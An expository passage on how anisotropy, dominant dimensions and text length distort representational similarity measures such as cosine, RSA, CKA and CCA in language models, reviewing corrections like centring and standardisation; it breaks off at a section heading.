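# How anisotropy and other spurious structure distort measures of representational similarity

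## How activations are compared and what anisotropy is

Representational similarity is how alike the internal activations of neural networks are, whether between two networks, two layers of one network, or two inputs to the same layer. Researchers measure it to learn whether separately trained models develop the same internal organisation, at what depth a model's processing changes, or whether a language model places two sentences close together because they mean similar things. They use a small family of formulas, several of which have a known weakness when applied to language models. The activation vectors of these models are spread very unevenly across the available directions, a property called anisotropy. A handful of directions can therefore determine most of a score, even if they have little to do with what the researcher wanted to compare.

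A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. This vector is called a contextual embedding because it depends on the surrounding text. For example, "light" has different vectors in sentences about lamps and luggage. Older word embeddings gave each word a single vector for all its uses. To study a layer, a researcher runs $n$ inputs through the model, collects one vector per input and stacks them into an activation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per dimension of the layer.

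Researchers use "similarity" to describe both comparisons between two rows of one such matrix and comparisons between two whole matrices. The two kinds of comparison use different formulas, and anisotropy affects them differently.

### Two vectors in one model

Cosine similarity is the usual choice for two vectors $x$ and $y$. It divides their inner product by their lengths:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

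The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the vectors:

$$d(x,y)=\|x-y\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}$$

Both formulas pair each coordinate of $x$ with the same-numbered coordinate of $y$. This makes sense within one layer of one model but not between two models, because the order of the dimensions in a trained network is arbitrary and the two layers may have different widths.

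### Two whole representations

The measures for this case take two activation matrices, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows correspond to the same $n$ inputs in the same order. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ don't correspond, and the measures differ in how they handle this.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to relate brain measurements, behaviour and computational models. RSA starts with the distance between every pair of inputs inside each representation. The $n \times n$ table of these distances is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, for instance, used 96 stimuli in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, and filled each cell of a 96 × 96 table with 1 minus the Pearson correlation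 $r$ of two response patterns. The score is then the correlation between the two tables:

$$D_{ij}=1-r(x_i,x_j),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(v(D^X),\,v(D^Y)\big)$$

Here $v$ contains the entries below the diagonal (4,560 for 96 stimuli), and $\rho$ is traditionally Spearman's rank correlation. Many researchers use cosine or Euclidean distance instead of Pearson correlation inside the RDM, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

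Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The first step is centring: subtract from each column its mean. After that, the table $K=XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in $X$, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for $Y$. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table read as one long vector:

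$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Scores run from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still lists CKA among the most widely used measures, but the name covers more than one calculation. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, reviewed the code of five published studies and needed 12 names to distinguish the variants of CKA. The variants differ in the kernel (the function that compares two inputs), the statistical estimator and the way they convert the result into a final score. They gave widely different values on the same pair of synthetic datasets, and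 no simple rescaling turned one into another.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for the weights $w$ and $z$ that make two weighted sums of columns, $Xw$ and $Yz$, correlate as strongly as possible. That maximum is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. The search then repeats for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a common score is the average over all $p$ of them, where $p$ is the width of the narrower representation:

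$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,z_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yz_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

Procrustes distance is what remains between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) centres the columns first. It also defines an angular version that does not depend on the overall size of the activations. The cosine of this angular version is $\|X^\top Y\|_*/(\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$.

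The table below lists the changes that leave each score unchanged. For cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, the same change applies to both vectors, while for the other measures it may apply to only one of the two representations. "Rotation" includes reflections, a common shift adds the same vector to every row, and an invertible linear map can stretch, squeeze and shear the space in any way that loses no information.

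| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Common shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | same | same | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance | same | changes | same | changes |
| RSA on 1 − Pearson | changes | same | same only for an equal shift in every coordinate | changes |
| RSA on cosine distance | same | same | changes | changes |
| RSA on Euclidean distance | same | same | same | changes |
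| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes |
| Mean CCA | same | same | same | same |
| Procrustes distance, centred | same | changes | same | changes |

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys these measures and many more. The table differs from the survey in two places. The survey treats Procrustes distance without centring, so a shift changes the score. It also describes RSA with Pearson correlation as unaffected by shifts, but this is true only if the shift adds the same amount to every coordinate, because Pearson's formula subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates. A shift that is large in three coordinates and absent elsewhere changes the RDM, and uneven shifts like this are the main concern in language models.

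Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should be unchanged by every invertible linear map, as CCA is. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced a variant of CCA for deep networks, argue that it should, since the next linear layer could undo any such map without altering what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues disagree. They prove that once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure with this property gives the same score to all representations of full rank, however different they are. They also point out that gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). On this view, the variance along a direction carries information that a measure should keep.

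To test this, they trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier from different starting weights and used each measure to match layers in one copy to layers in another. Linear CKA found the correct layer in 99.3% of cases and mean CCA in 1.4%. This gap doesn't fully extend to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where all the measures performed well above a trivial level.

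### Anisotropy and the 0.95 problem

Anisotropy is uneven use of directions by a set of vectors. The common way to quantify it is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs:

$$A=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\cos(x,y)]$$

For vectors spread evenly over all directions, $A$ is 0. As $A$ approaches 1, the vectors concentrate in a narrow cone. If $u$ is a vector rescaled to length 1, then for independent draws $A$ equals $\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|^2$, the squared length of the average unit vector. The mean cosine therefore detects only a direction that the vectors have in common.

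Concern about anisotropy in contextual embeddings goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which examined the pre-trained models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo has two recurrent hidden layers. BERT and GPT-2 are Transformers, and Ethayarajh used the 12-layer versions of both. BERT takes in the text on both sides of a word, while GPT-2 takes in only the text before it. He ran sentences from semantic-similarity benchmarks through all three models, kept the words that occurred in at least five different contexts, and measured every layer, including the input layer.

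The average cosine similarity between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which does not use context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also generally became more anisotropic in higher layers, though BERT's last layer was less anisotropic than the one before it.

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector depends on its context. One of his measures was self-similarity, the average cosine between the vectors of the same word in different sentences. A self-similarity of 0.95 can support opposite conclusions, depending on the average cosine between random pairs of words. If that average is 0, the word's vector barely changes from one sentence to the next. If it is 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of two random words usually are, so context changes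 the vector a great deal.

His correction was to estimate the average cosine of random words separately for each layer $\ell$, from 1,000 sampled word vectors, and subtract it:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^{*}_{\ell}(w)=\mathrm{SelfSim}_{\ell}(w)-A_{\ell}$$

In the example, the adjusted scores are 0.95 and −0.04. The correction also changed the results for words in the same sentence. In GPT-2, their raw similarity was high, but about as high as that of random words, so almost nothing remained after the subtraction. In BERT and ELMo, a similarity of more than 0.20 remained in all but one layer.

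Subtracting the baseline shifts the zero point without rescaling the scores, which limits what the adjusted scores can show. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so in a layer where random pairs average 0.99, no adjusted score can exceed 0.01. Ethayarajh concluded that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific because its adjusted self-similarity is close to 0. But with a baseline so close to 1, that score would have been close to 0 almost regardless of how context-specific the layer was. The same problem affects his comparisons between layers, though less severely, because the maximum adjusted score falls as anisotropy rises. His measurements are also dated, since they cover three models from 2018 and 2019, but the arithmetic of the 0.95 example holds for any model.

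### A large mean and a large variance

A layer's vectors can share a large mean, so that they all point in roughly the same direction. They can also vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. In both cases the vectors are spread unevenly through the space, but the two affect similarity measures differently, and correcting one may not correct the other.

A large mean can push all cosine similarities close to 1. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two inputs have a cosine of 1 if their individual parts are identical, 100/101 (0.99) if they are perpendicular, as those of unrelated inputs tend to be in a high-dimensional space, and 99/101 (0.98) if they are opposite. The cosine therefore varies only between 0.98 and 1, however much the individual parts differ. A single coordinate with a very large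 mean is enough to cause this. The common part does not affect Euclidean distance, which is 0, 1.41 and 2 in the three cases. Centring the vectors removes the problem for cosine too, giving 1, 0 and −1. CKA, CCA and centred Procrustes distance already include this step, but RSA on cosine distances does not. Spearman's correlation would still avoid the problem in this example, because it depends only on the order of the distances, which the common part does not change.

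All of a layer's variance can lie along a single line even when the average cosine between random pairs of vectors is 0. This happens if half the vectors point in one direction and the other half in exactly the opposite direction. By the usual definition, such a layer has no anisotropy, and centring changes nothing because the mean is already zero. The share of variance along the first principal component measures this imbalance. Ethayarajh used that share as the baseline for another of his measures, the fraction of the variation in one word's vectors that a single direction can account for.

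Kornblith and colleagues give an expansion of CKA that shows how variance enters the score. Write $u_i$ for the $i$-th principal component of $X$, as a unit-length list of its values over the $n$ inputs, and $\lambda_i$ for the variance along it (up to a constant factor). Write $u'_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ for the same quantities in $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

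The mean squared canonical correlation is the same sum of squared overlaps $\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2$ without the weights $\lambda$, divided by the number of dimensions. CKA therefore weights each squared overlap in proportion to the variance $u_i$ explains in $X$ times the variance $u'_j$ explains in $Y$, while CCA weights them all equally.

The same two representations can score as almost unrelated, half alike or nearly identical, depending on how heavily the measure weights high-variance directions. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have 100 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along one dominant direction and a variance of 1 along each of the other 99. Suppose also that they agree perfectly on the dominant direction and are otherwise uncorrelated. The dominant direction carries about half of the total variance, 100 parts out of 199. Mean CCA is 1/100, or 0.01. The cosine in the angular version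 of Procrustes distance is 100/199, or 0.50. Linear CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. Centring doesn't change these scores, because all three formulas already use centred columns.

### When structure is spurious

These figures are calculated correctly. The two representations agree on the direction that carries half their variance, and the CKA of 0.99 correctly reflects this, given how CKA weights directions. But it is misleading as evidence about the other 99 directions. Kornblith and colleagues call the measurement of similarity "an ill-defined problem", since it is not clear in general which aspects of a representation an index should focus on. Klabunde and colleagues likewise note that the context determines which changes should leave a score unchanged. Rotation usually should, but not in word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as one that runs from "bright" to "dark", because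 rotation destroys those meanings.

Structure in activations is spurious, or an artefact, if it changes a similarity score but is irrelevant to the question the score is being used to answer. The same structure can therefore be an artefact in one study and not in another. For example, if the dominant direction in a layer encodes how early a token appears in the text, it is an artefact in a study of word meaning. Two unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity because both appear early in a text, and two models can have a high CKA because both encode position, even if they represent meaning differently. In a study of how models represent word order, the same direction is part of what the researcher wants to measure, and removing it before the comparison would discard the relevant signal.

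A direction can distort a similarity measure even if the model uses it. For example, a model may need information about token position to predict the next word, but the directions that encode position would still distort a study of word meaning.

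## The view that activations should be corrected before they are compared

Some researchers hold that the usual similarity formulas are adequate and that the problem lies in the activations. When a few dimensions determine a similarity score but matter little to the model, these researchers would transform the activations so that no dimension dominates, then compute the same score. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) made the fullest case for this view. They measured how much of cosine similarity comes from a few dimensions, tested whether the models' predictions depend on those dimensions, and checked whether corrected activations agree better with human ratings of word meaning.

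### How one dimension can determine a cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so it splits exactly into one contribution per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{CC}_i(u,v),\qquad \mathrm{CC}_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dimensions' average contributions over random pairs add up to the anisotropy $A$, so dividing one of them by $A$ gives that dimension's share. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated these shares in every layer of four Transformers: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (which learns to predict the tokens of a text in varying orders). All four have 768 dimensions, so an even split would give each dimension 0.13%. On 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia, one dimension accounted for 99.0% of the average cosine in XLNet's layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. The narrow cone that Ethayarajh had described therefore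 lies along one axis, or a few, and the vectors may be spread quite evenly over the remaining dimensions.

A dimension can contribute most of the average cosine similarity without determining which pairs look similar. For example, a layer might have 767 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and one more dimension that always equals 50. The inner product of two vectors then averages $50^2=2500$, and the squared length of each vector is about $2500+767=3267$. The expected cosine is therefore about 2500/3267, or 0.77, all of it from the constant dimension. But the cosines of individual pairs differ from this average by only about 0.01, and those differences come entirely from the other 767 dimensions.

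If the last dimension instead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50, the average cosine drops to about zero, but that dimension causes nearly all the variation in the score. The product of two values in that dimension has a standard deviation of 2,500, against about 28 for the sum of the other 767 products. Two vectors with values of typical size in that dimension have a cosine near 0.77 if the signs of those values match and near −0.77 if they don't.

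To tell these cases apart in real models, Timkey and van Schijndel recalculated the cosines without the $k$ dimensions that contribute most, and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is close to 1 if removing those dimensions made little difference to which pairs are similar. The table gives their results for the layers that appear in both analyses, with two older word embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe, for comparison.

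| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the top dimension | $r^2$ without the top dimension | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
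| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

BERT's layer 11 behaves like the second version of the example. Without its top dimension, the remaining 767 explain under 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In XLNet's layer 12, they explain only 2.8%. The top dimension in GPT-2's last layer is more like the constant at 50: it supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but removing it leaves most of the pattern intact. In GPT-2's layer 11, three dimensions contribute about 27% each, so the effect appears only when all three are removed. Euclidean distance gave similar results. Since a common mean doesn't affect it, the dominant dimensions must also have a very large variance.

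### Whether the models' predictions depend on these dimensions

If a model relied mainly on its dominant dimensions, a score that reflects mainly those dimensions would describe the model well. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by ablation. They fixed one dimension at zero in one of the last four layers and compared the model's predicted probabilities for a token before and after. Their measure of importance is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over $n$ inputs, which is zero if the predictions don't change:

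$$I(i,\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid \text{dimension } i \text{ of layer } \ell = 0)\big]$$

In the last layer of all four models, the dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity did not influence predictions to a comparable degree. The mismatch was smallest in BERT. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions. This is especially surprising in XLNet, where the dominant dimension in the last layer averages 180, while the other dimensions average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

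The ablations show that a dimension can account for most of a cosine similarity while having only a small effect on the predictions made from the same layer. They don't show that dominant dimensions are useless. Zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary dimension did, and Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found outlier dimensions in BERT whose removal damages the model.

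The dominant dimensions also respond to features that have little to do with word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the highest-variance dimension in layer 11 of each model and found that its values for the first token of the input, full stops or both were clearly separate from those for other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. In RoBERTa the figures were above 0.99 and 0.56. Raw cosine is therefore a misleading measure of similarity in meaning for opening words, because it is high for nearly any pair of them.

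### What a common mean does to RSA

The distortion is easiest to see in single cosines, but RSA uses only the pattern of distances across many pairs. Let $m$ be the mean that all vectors in a layer share, and write two of them as $x=m+a$ and $y=m+b$. Let $a_\perp$ and $b_\perp$ be the parts of $a$ and $b$ perpendicular to $m$. If $m$ is much longer than $a$ and $b$, rescaling $x$ to length 1 gives approximately $(m+a_\perp)/\|m\|$. The part of $a$ that lies along $m$ changes only the length of $x$, which cosine ignores. For two vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared distance between them, so

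$$1-\cos(x,y)\approx\frac{\|a_\perp-b_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|m\|^2}$$

If the constant dimension in the earlier example is 500 instead of 50, the average squared distance between the individual parts is $2\times767=1534$, and the average cosine distance is $1534/(2\times500^2)$, or about 0.003. Every entry of the RDM shrinks towards zero. But the denominator is the same for every pair, which preserves much of the ordering of the distances. A common factor changes neither Spearman's nor Pearson's correlation between two RDMs.

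The surviving order differs slightly from the one centred vectors would give. After centring, cosine depends on the angle between $a$ and $b$, not on their lengths. With a large common mean, cosine distance behaves like squared Euclidean distance, so an input with an unusually long individual part looks far from all the others. Differences along $m$ disappear. If some direction perpendicular to $m$ has a very large variance, it dominates the squared distances just as it would without the common mean. Rounding can also destroy the order. In the 16-bit format that many researchers use for activations, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so cosines stored that way would take only about six different values between 0.997 and 1.

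Speech models provide evidence that the ordering of similarities can survive anisotropy in practice. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) studied XLSR-53, a 24-layer Transformer trained on audio in 53 languages. Random pairs of its vectors had an average cosine of 0.46, and in nearly every layer one dimension had a mean far above the rest. In layer 10 the largest mean was 86, the second largest 15 and the median 0.9. The researchers used 300 recordings of 30 Spanish words to rank 1,000 sentences by how likely they were to contain each word. They compared the recordings with the sentences using raw cosine and an algorithm that aligns sequences of different speeds.

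In the best layer, an average of 5.5 of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the word, compared with 1.7 for a standard set of acoustic features. One hit was guaranteed because the query's own recording was among the 1,000. Retrieval worked even in the last layers, where the cosines barely varied. Uncorrected cosines can therefore still rank inputs usefully, but the experiment didn't test whether correcting them would improve the ranking.

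The same reasoning rules out one tempting repair. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 12 models from six families by applying RSA to their vectors for 21 emotions. The instruction-tuned models of five families had RDMs that correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997. Jeong first tried to adjust each RDM for the model's anisotropy:

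$$D'=\frac{D-(1-A)}{\mathrm{std}(D)}$$

Subtracting a constant from every entry and dividing by a positive one can't change the result. The entries keep their ranks, so Spearman's correlation stays the same, and the scale factors cancel in Pearson's correlation. The same argument applies to Ethayarajh's subtraction of the random-pair baseline. Jeong suggests that a non-linear transformation of the entries could make a difference, but one that preserves their order still leaves Spearman's correlation unchanged. To be effective, a correction generally has to act on the vectors before the distances are computed.

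Jeong recommends reporting each model's anisotropy alongside raw cosine scores, and treating the scores as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. The results for Gemma don't support that threshold very well. Jeong had already centred the emotion vectors by subtracting the average of all 21, which largely removed the common mean behind Gemma's anisotropy of 0.997 before the comparison. The entries of Gemma's RDM also had a standard deviation of 0.333, the largest of any model, whereas random noise spread evenly over its 1,152 dimensions would give cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A few high-variance directions probably dominated the centred vectors, but Jeong didn't test this by removing the top principal components. The instruction-tuned Gemma also exceeded the threshold, with an anisotropy of 0.982, yet it correlated at 0.53 to 0.63 with the five other instruction-tuned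 models.

### Four corrections and what each repairs

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human judgement. They used four sets of word pairs, 4,577 pairs in all, that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. For each word, they averaged its vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They scored each layer by the Spearman correlation between the model's similarities and the ratings, averaged over the four sets. This tests word meaning in general, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes much of what context adds to a word's vector.

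**Centring**, with the mean estimated from a sample of text, fully corrects the first version of the example but does not help with the second. Similarly, centring alone substantially improved agreement with human ratings in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions have such large variance that they still determined the cosines.

Centring also makes different models look more alike. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 30 sets of representations from language, image and combined models by measuring how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models have in common. Subtracting each model's mean and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised this overlap for every pair of models. They interpret the mean as a bias specific to each model that hides shared structure, and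 caution that subtler biases may remain. The increase in overlap does not establish that the means were irrelevant to the models, because a feature that differs between two models can still be important to each of them.

**Standardisation** subtracts the mean of each dimension and then divides by its standard deviation $s_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-m_i}{s_i}$$

All dimensions then have variance 1, which fixes the problem in both versions of the example. In Timkey and van Schijndel's test, standardisation was the most successful correction, with consistent gains in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Earlier studies had found that agreement with human ratings drops sharply towards the end of the network, and researchers had attributed this to specialisation for the training task. After standardisation, the last layers matched human ratings as well as the middle ones did, or better. The last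 layers therefore did contain information about word meaning, which a few dimensions had obscured.

Standardisation works one coordinate at a time, so it cannot remove a dominant direction that is spread evenly across them. Suppose a variance of 2,500 lies along a direction with equal weight in all 768 coordinates, instead of in one of them. Every coordinate then has the same variance, about 4.3, so standardisation divides them all by the same number and the direction stays just as dominant. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges dimensions that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise.

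**Removing the top principal components** deals with dominant directions wherever they point. The method comes from Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, who developed it for Word2Vec, GloVe and similar embeddings. They subtract the mean, find the directions $u_1,\dots,u_D$ along which the centred vectors $\tilde{x}$ vary most, and delete those directions entirely:

$$x'=\tilde{x}-\sum_{i=1}^{D}(u_i^\top\tilde{x})\,u_i$$

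They recommend setting $D$, the number of top directions removed, to about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. This reverses the usual practice in noise reduction, which is to discard the directions with the least variance. They argue that the top directions carry something other than meaning, because a word's position along the first two tracked how common the word is. The correction improved Word2Vec's agreement with human ratings on all seven sets of word pairs they tried. GloVe improved on six, but on the oldest set, RG65, its correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

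The method worked less well on contextual embeddings. Following the rule, Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components from the 768-dimensional models. This was generally effective, but it barely changed how closely the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 matched human ratings. In RoBERTa, removing only the first component worked better. In GPT-2's last layer, no choice of $D$ brought a significant gain. The method also removes each chosen component entirely, so any meaning that lies along it is lost with the artefact.

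**Rank correlation** replaces the values in each vector with their ranks within that vector, then correlates the ranks of two vectors. RSA often ends with a Spearman correlation too, but that one ranks distances and doesn't correct for dominant dimensions within the vectors. In a 768-dimensional vector, the largest value becomes rank 768 whether it is 50 or 5,000, and that rank accounts for about 0.4% of the variance of the ranks. The method needs no reference sample, whereas the other three depend on the texts that supply the mean, the standard deviations or the components. It raised agreement with human ratings in all layers of all four models, though often by less than standardisation or removing components. Like standardisation, it can't detect a dominant direction spread over many coordinates. Unrelated words also still look alike if the means of many dimensions differ moderately, because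 all vectors then share much of their rank order.

| Correction | Large common mean | Single coordinate with a very large variance | Dominant direction spread over many coordinates | Needs a reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | removes it | no effect | no effect | yes |
| Standardisation | removes it | equalises it | may leave it dominant | yes |
| Removing top components | removes it | removes it if among the top $D$ | removes it if among the top $D$ | yes |
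| Rank correlation | limits it only if it sits in few coordinates | limits it | may leave it dominant | no |

Timkey and van Schijndel studied models from 2018 and 2019. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 text encoders, including Qwen2.5-7B and other models from 2024, on seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled by similarity or relation. In nine encoders, a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. For these nine, using rank correlation instead of cosine raised Spearman's correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. For the other ten, the best of 18 alternatives to cosine raised it by only 0.001. Across all 19 encoders, the gain correlated linearly with the largest dimension's share of the variance, at 0.95.

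The type of training mattered only indirectly. Encoders trained to place similar sentences close together usually have no dominant dimension. E5-Mistral has one despite such training, and rank correlation helped there too. Parupudi then projected out the dominant directions. On the nine encoders, cosine recovered most of what it had lost, and the advantage of the alternatives nearly vanished. On the other ten, the same step changed little. Changing the measure and removing the dominant directions therefore seem to correct the same problem. As Parupudi notes, this doesn't conclusively prove the cause, because removing a direction also removes anything else that lies along it. Pearson correlation, which many researchers use inside RDMs, ordered the sentence pairs almost exactly as cosine did, so switching from cosine to Pearson doesn't correct the problem.

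### Text length, and a correction that reverses a result

The length of a text can also affect cosine similarity through the common mean. To represent a whole sentence or document, researchers often average the vectors of its tokens, a step called mean pooling. The common mean is the same in every token and survives the averaging, while the individual parts partly cancel. Longer texts therefore end up closer to the common mean, and so closer to each other. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the size of this effect for tokens that are independent draws with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. For two texts with $n_x$ and $n_y$ tokens,

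$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c/n_x}\,\sqrt{1+c/n_y}},\qquad c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|m\|^2}$$

They checked the formula on random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, $\sigma=1$ and a mean of length 10, which gives a $c$ of about 41. Two unrelated texts then have an expected cosine of 0.20 if each has 10 tokens, 0.71 with 100 tokens each, and 0.88 with 300. A large $c$ means that the common mean is weak, although Mitra and Kumar treat $c$ as a measure of anisotropy and conclude that the effect of length grows with it. That effect is small at both extremes, because cosines stay near 0 without a common mean and near 1 with a very strong one.

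Mitra and Kumar examined the claim that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They used 164 problems with solutions in four languages and measured how much closer each language is to Python than to the rest. In four code models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this measure. For translated sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine between English and French and 33% between English and German. These are correlations, and texts of different lengths can also differ in content. When Mitra and Kumar replaced cosine with CKA on matched tokens in one code model, the share explained by length and two other factors fell from 72% to 13%. They attribute this partly to CKA being unaffected by any invertible linear map, but CKA does not have this property. More likely reasons are that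 CKA centres the data and that the CKA analysis involved no pooling.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, separated length from content more cleanly. Researchers often use the average cosine between posts to judge whether online discussions have become more uniform since the release of ChatGPT. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With mean-pooled vectors from the language model DeBERTa-v3, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Liu's earlier study had reported that conservative discussion became more uniform after late 2022, based on a rise of 0.0081, about one eighth of that difference.

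They then replaced every comment in the full analysis with a random comment of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month. This placebo kept the lengths but discarded topic, author, period and political leaning, and it still reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. The same problem can arise in RSA. If two models both place long texts closer to their common mean, their RDMs will correlate for that reason, even if they represent the content differently.

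Centring did not remove the effect of length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean, the average cosine of the shortened comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. The pattern changed, but the average cosine was still higher at both extremes because very short and very long comments each occupy their own region away from the overall mean. Using an encoder trained for sentence similarity did not reliably remove the effect either. Of the two that Liu and Shu tried, mpnet was almost unaffected by length, but the average cosine in BGE rose from 0.452 to 0.612.

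Centring can reverse a genuine effect. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories with or without ideas from an AI system, and the assisted stories were more alike. Liu and Shu re-encoded the 293 stories with three encoders. With raw cosine, stories written with one AI idea were more alike than the unassisted ones by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centring, they appeared less alike in all three encoders, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

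The cause is that cosine similarity rescales every vector to length 1. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall mean, so their vectors were short after centring. Rescaling lengthened these vectors and made closely grouped stories look diverse. The AI-assisted conditions also contributed two thirds of the overall mean, so the unassisted stories lay further from it in a common direction, which made them look alike. The squared Euclidean distance from each story to its group's average involves no rescaling and is unchanged by centring, and it recovered the original effect.

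For the Reddit data, removing the first principal direction did no better. The estimated difference between the two political groups was 15.1 standard deviations if the analysis started in 2019 and −2.3 if it started in 2021. Comparing only comments of similar length, without changing the vectors, reduced the original estimate from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

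## The view that a different measure should be used

Other researchers look for a measure that gives dominant directions less weight, rather than changing the activations as Timkey and van Schijndel did. Most of this debate concerns linear CKA, because its score depends heavily on the directions with the most variance.

### How CKA weights a direction

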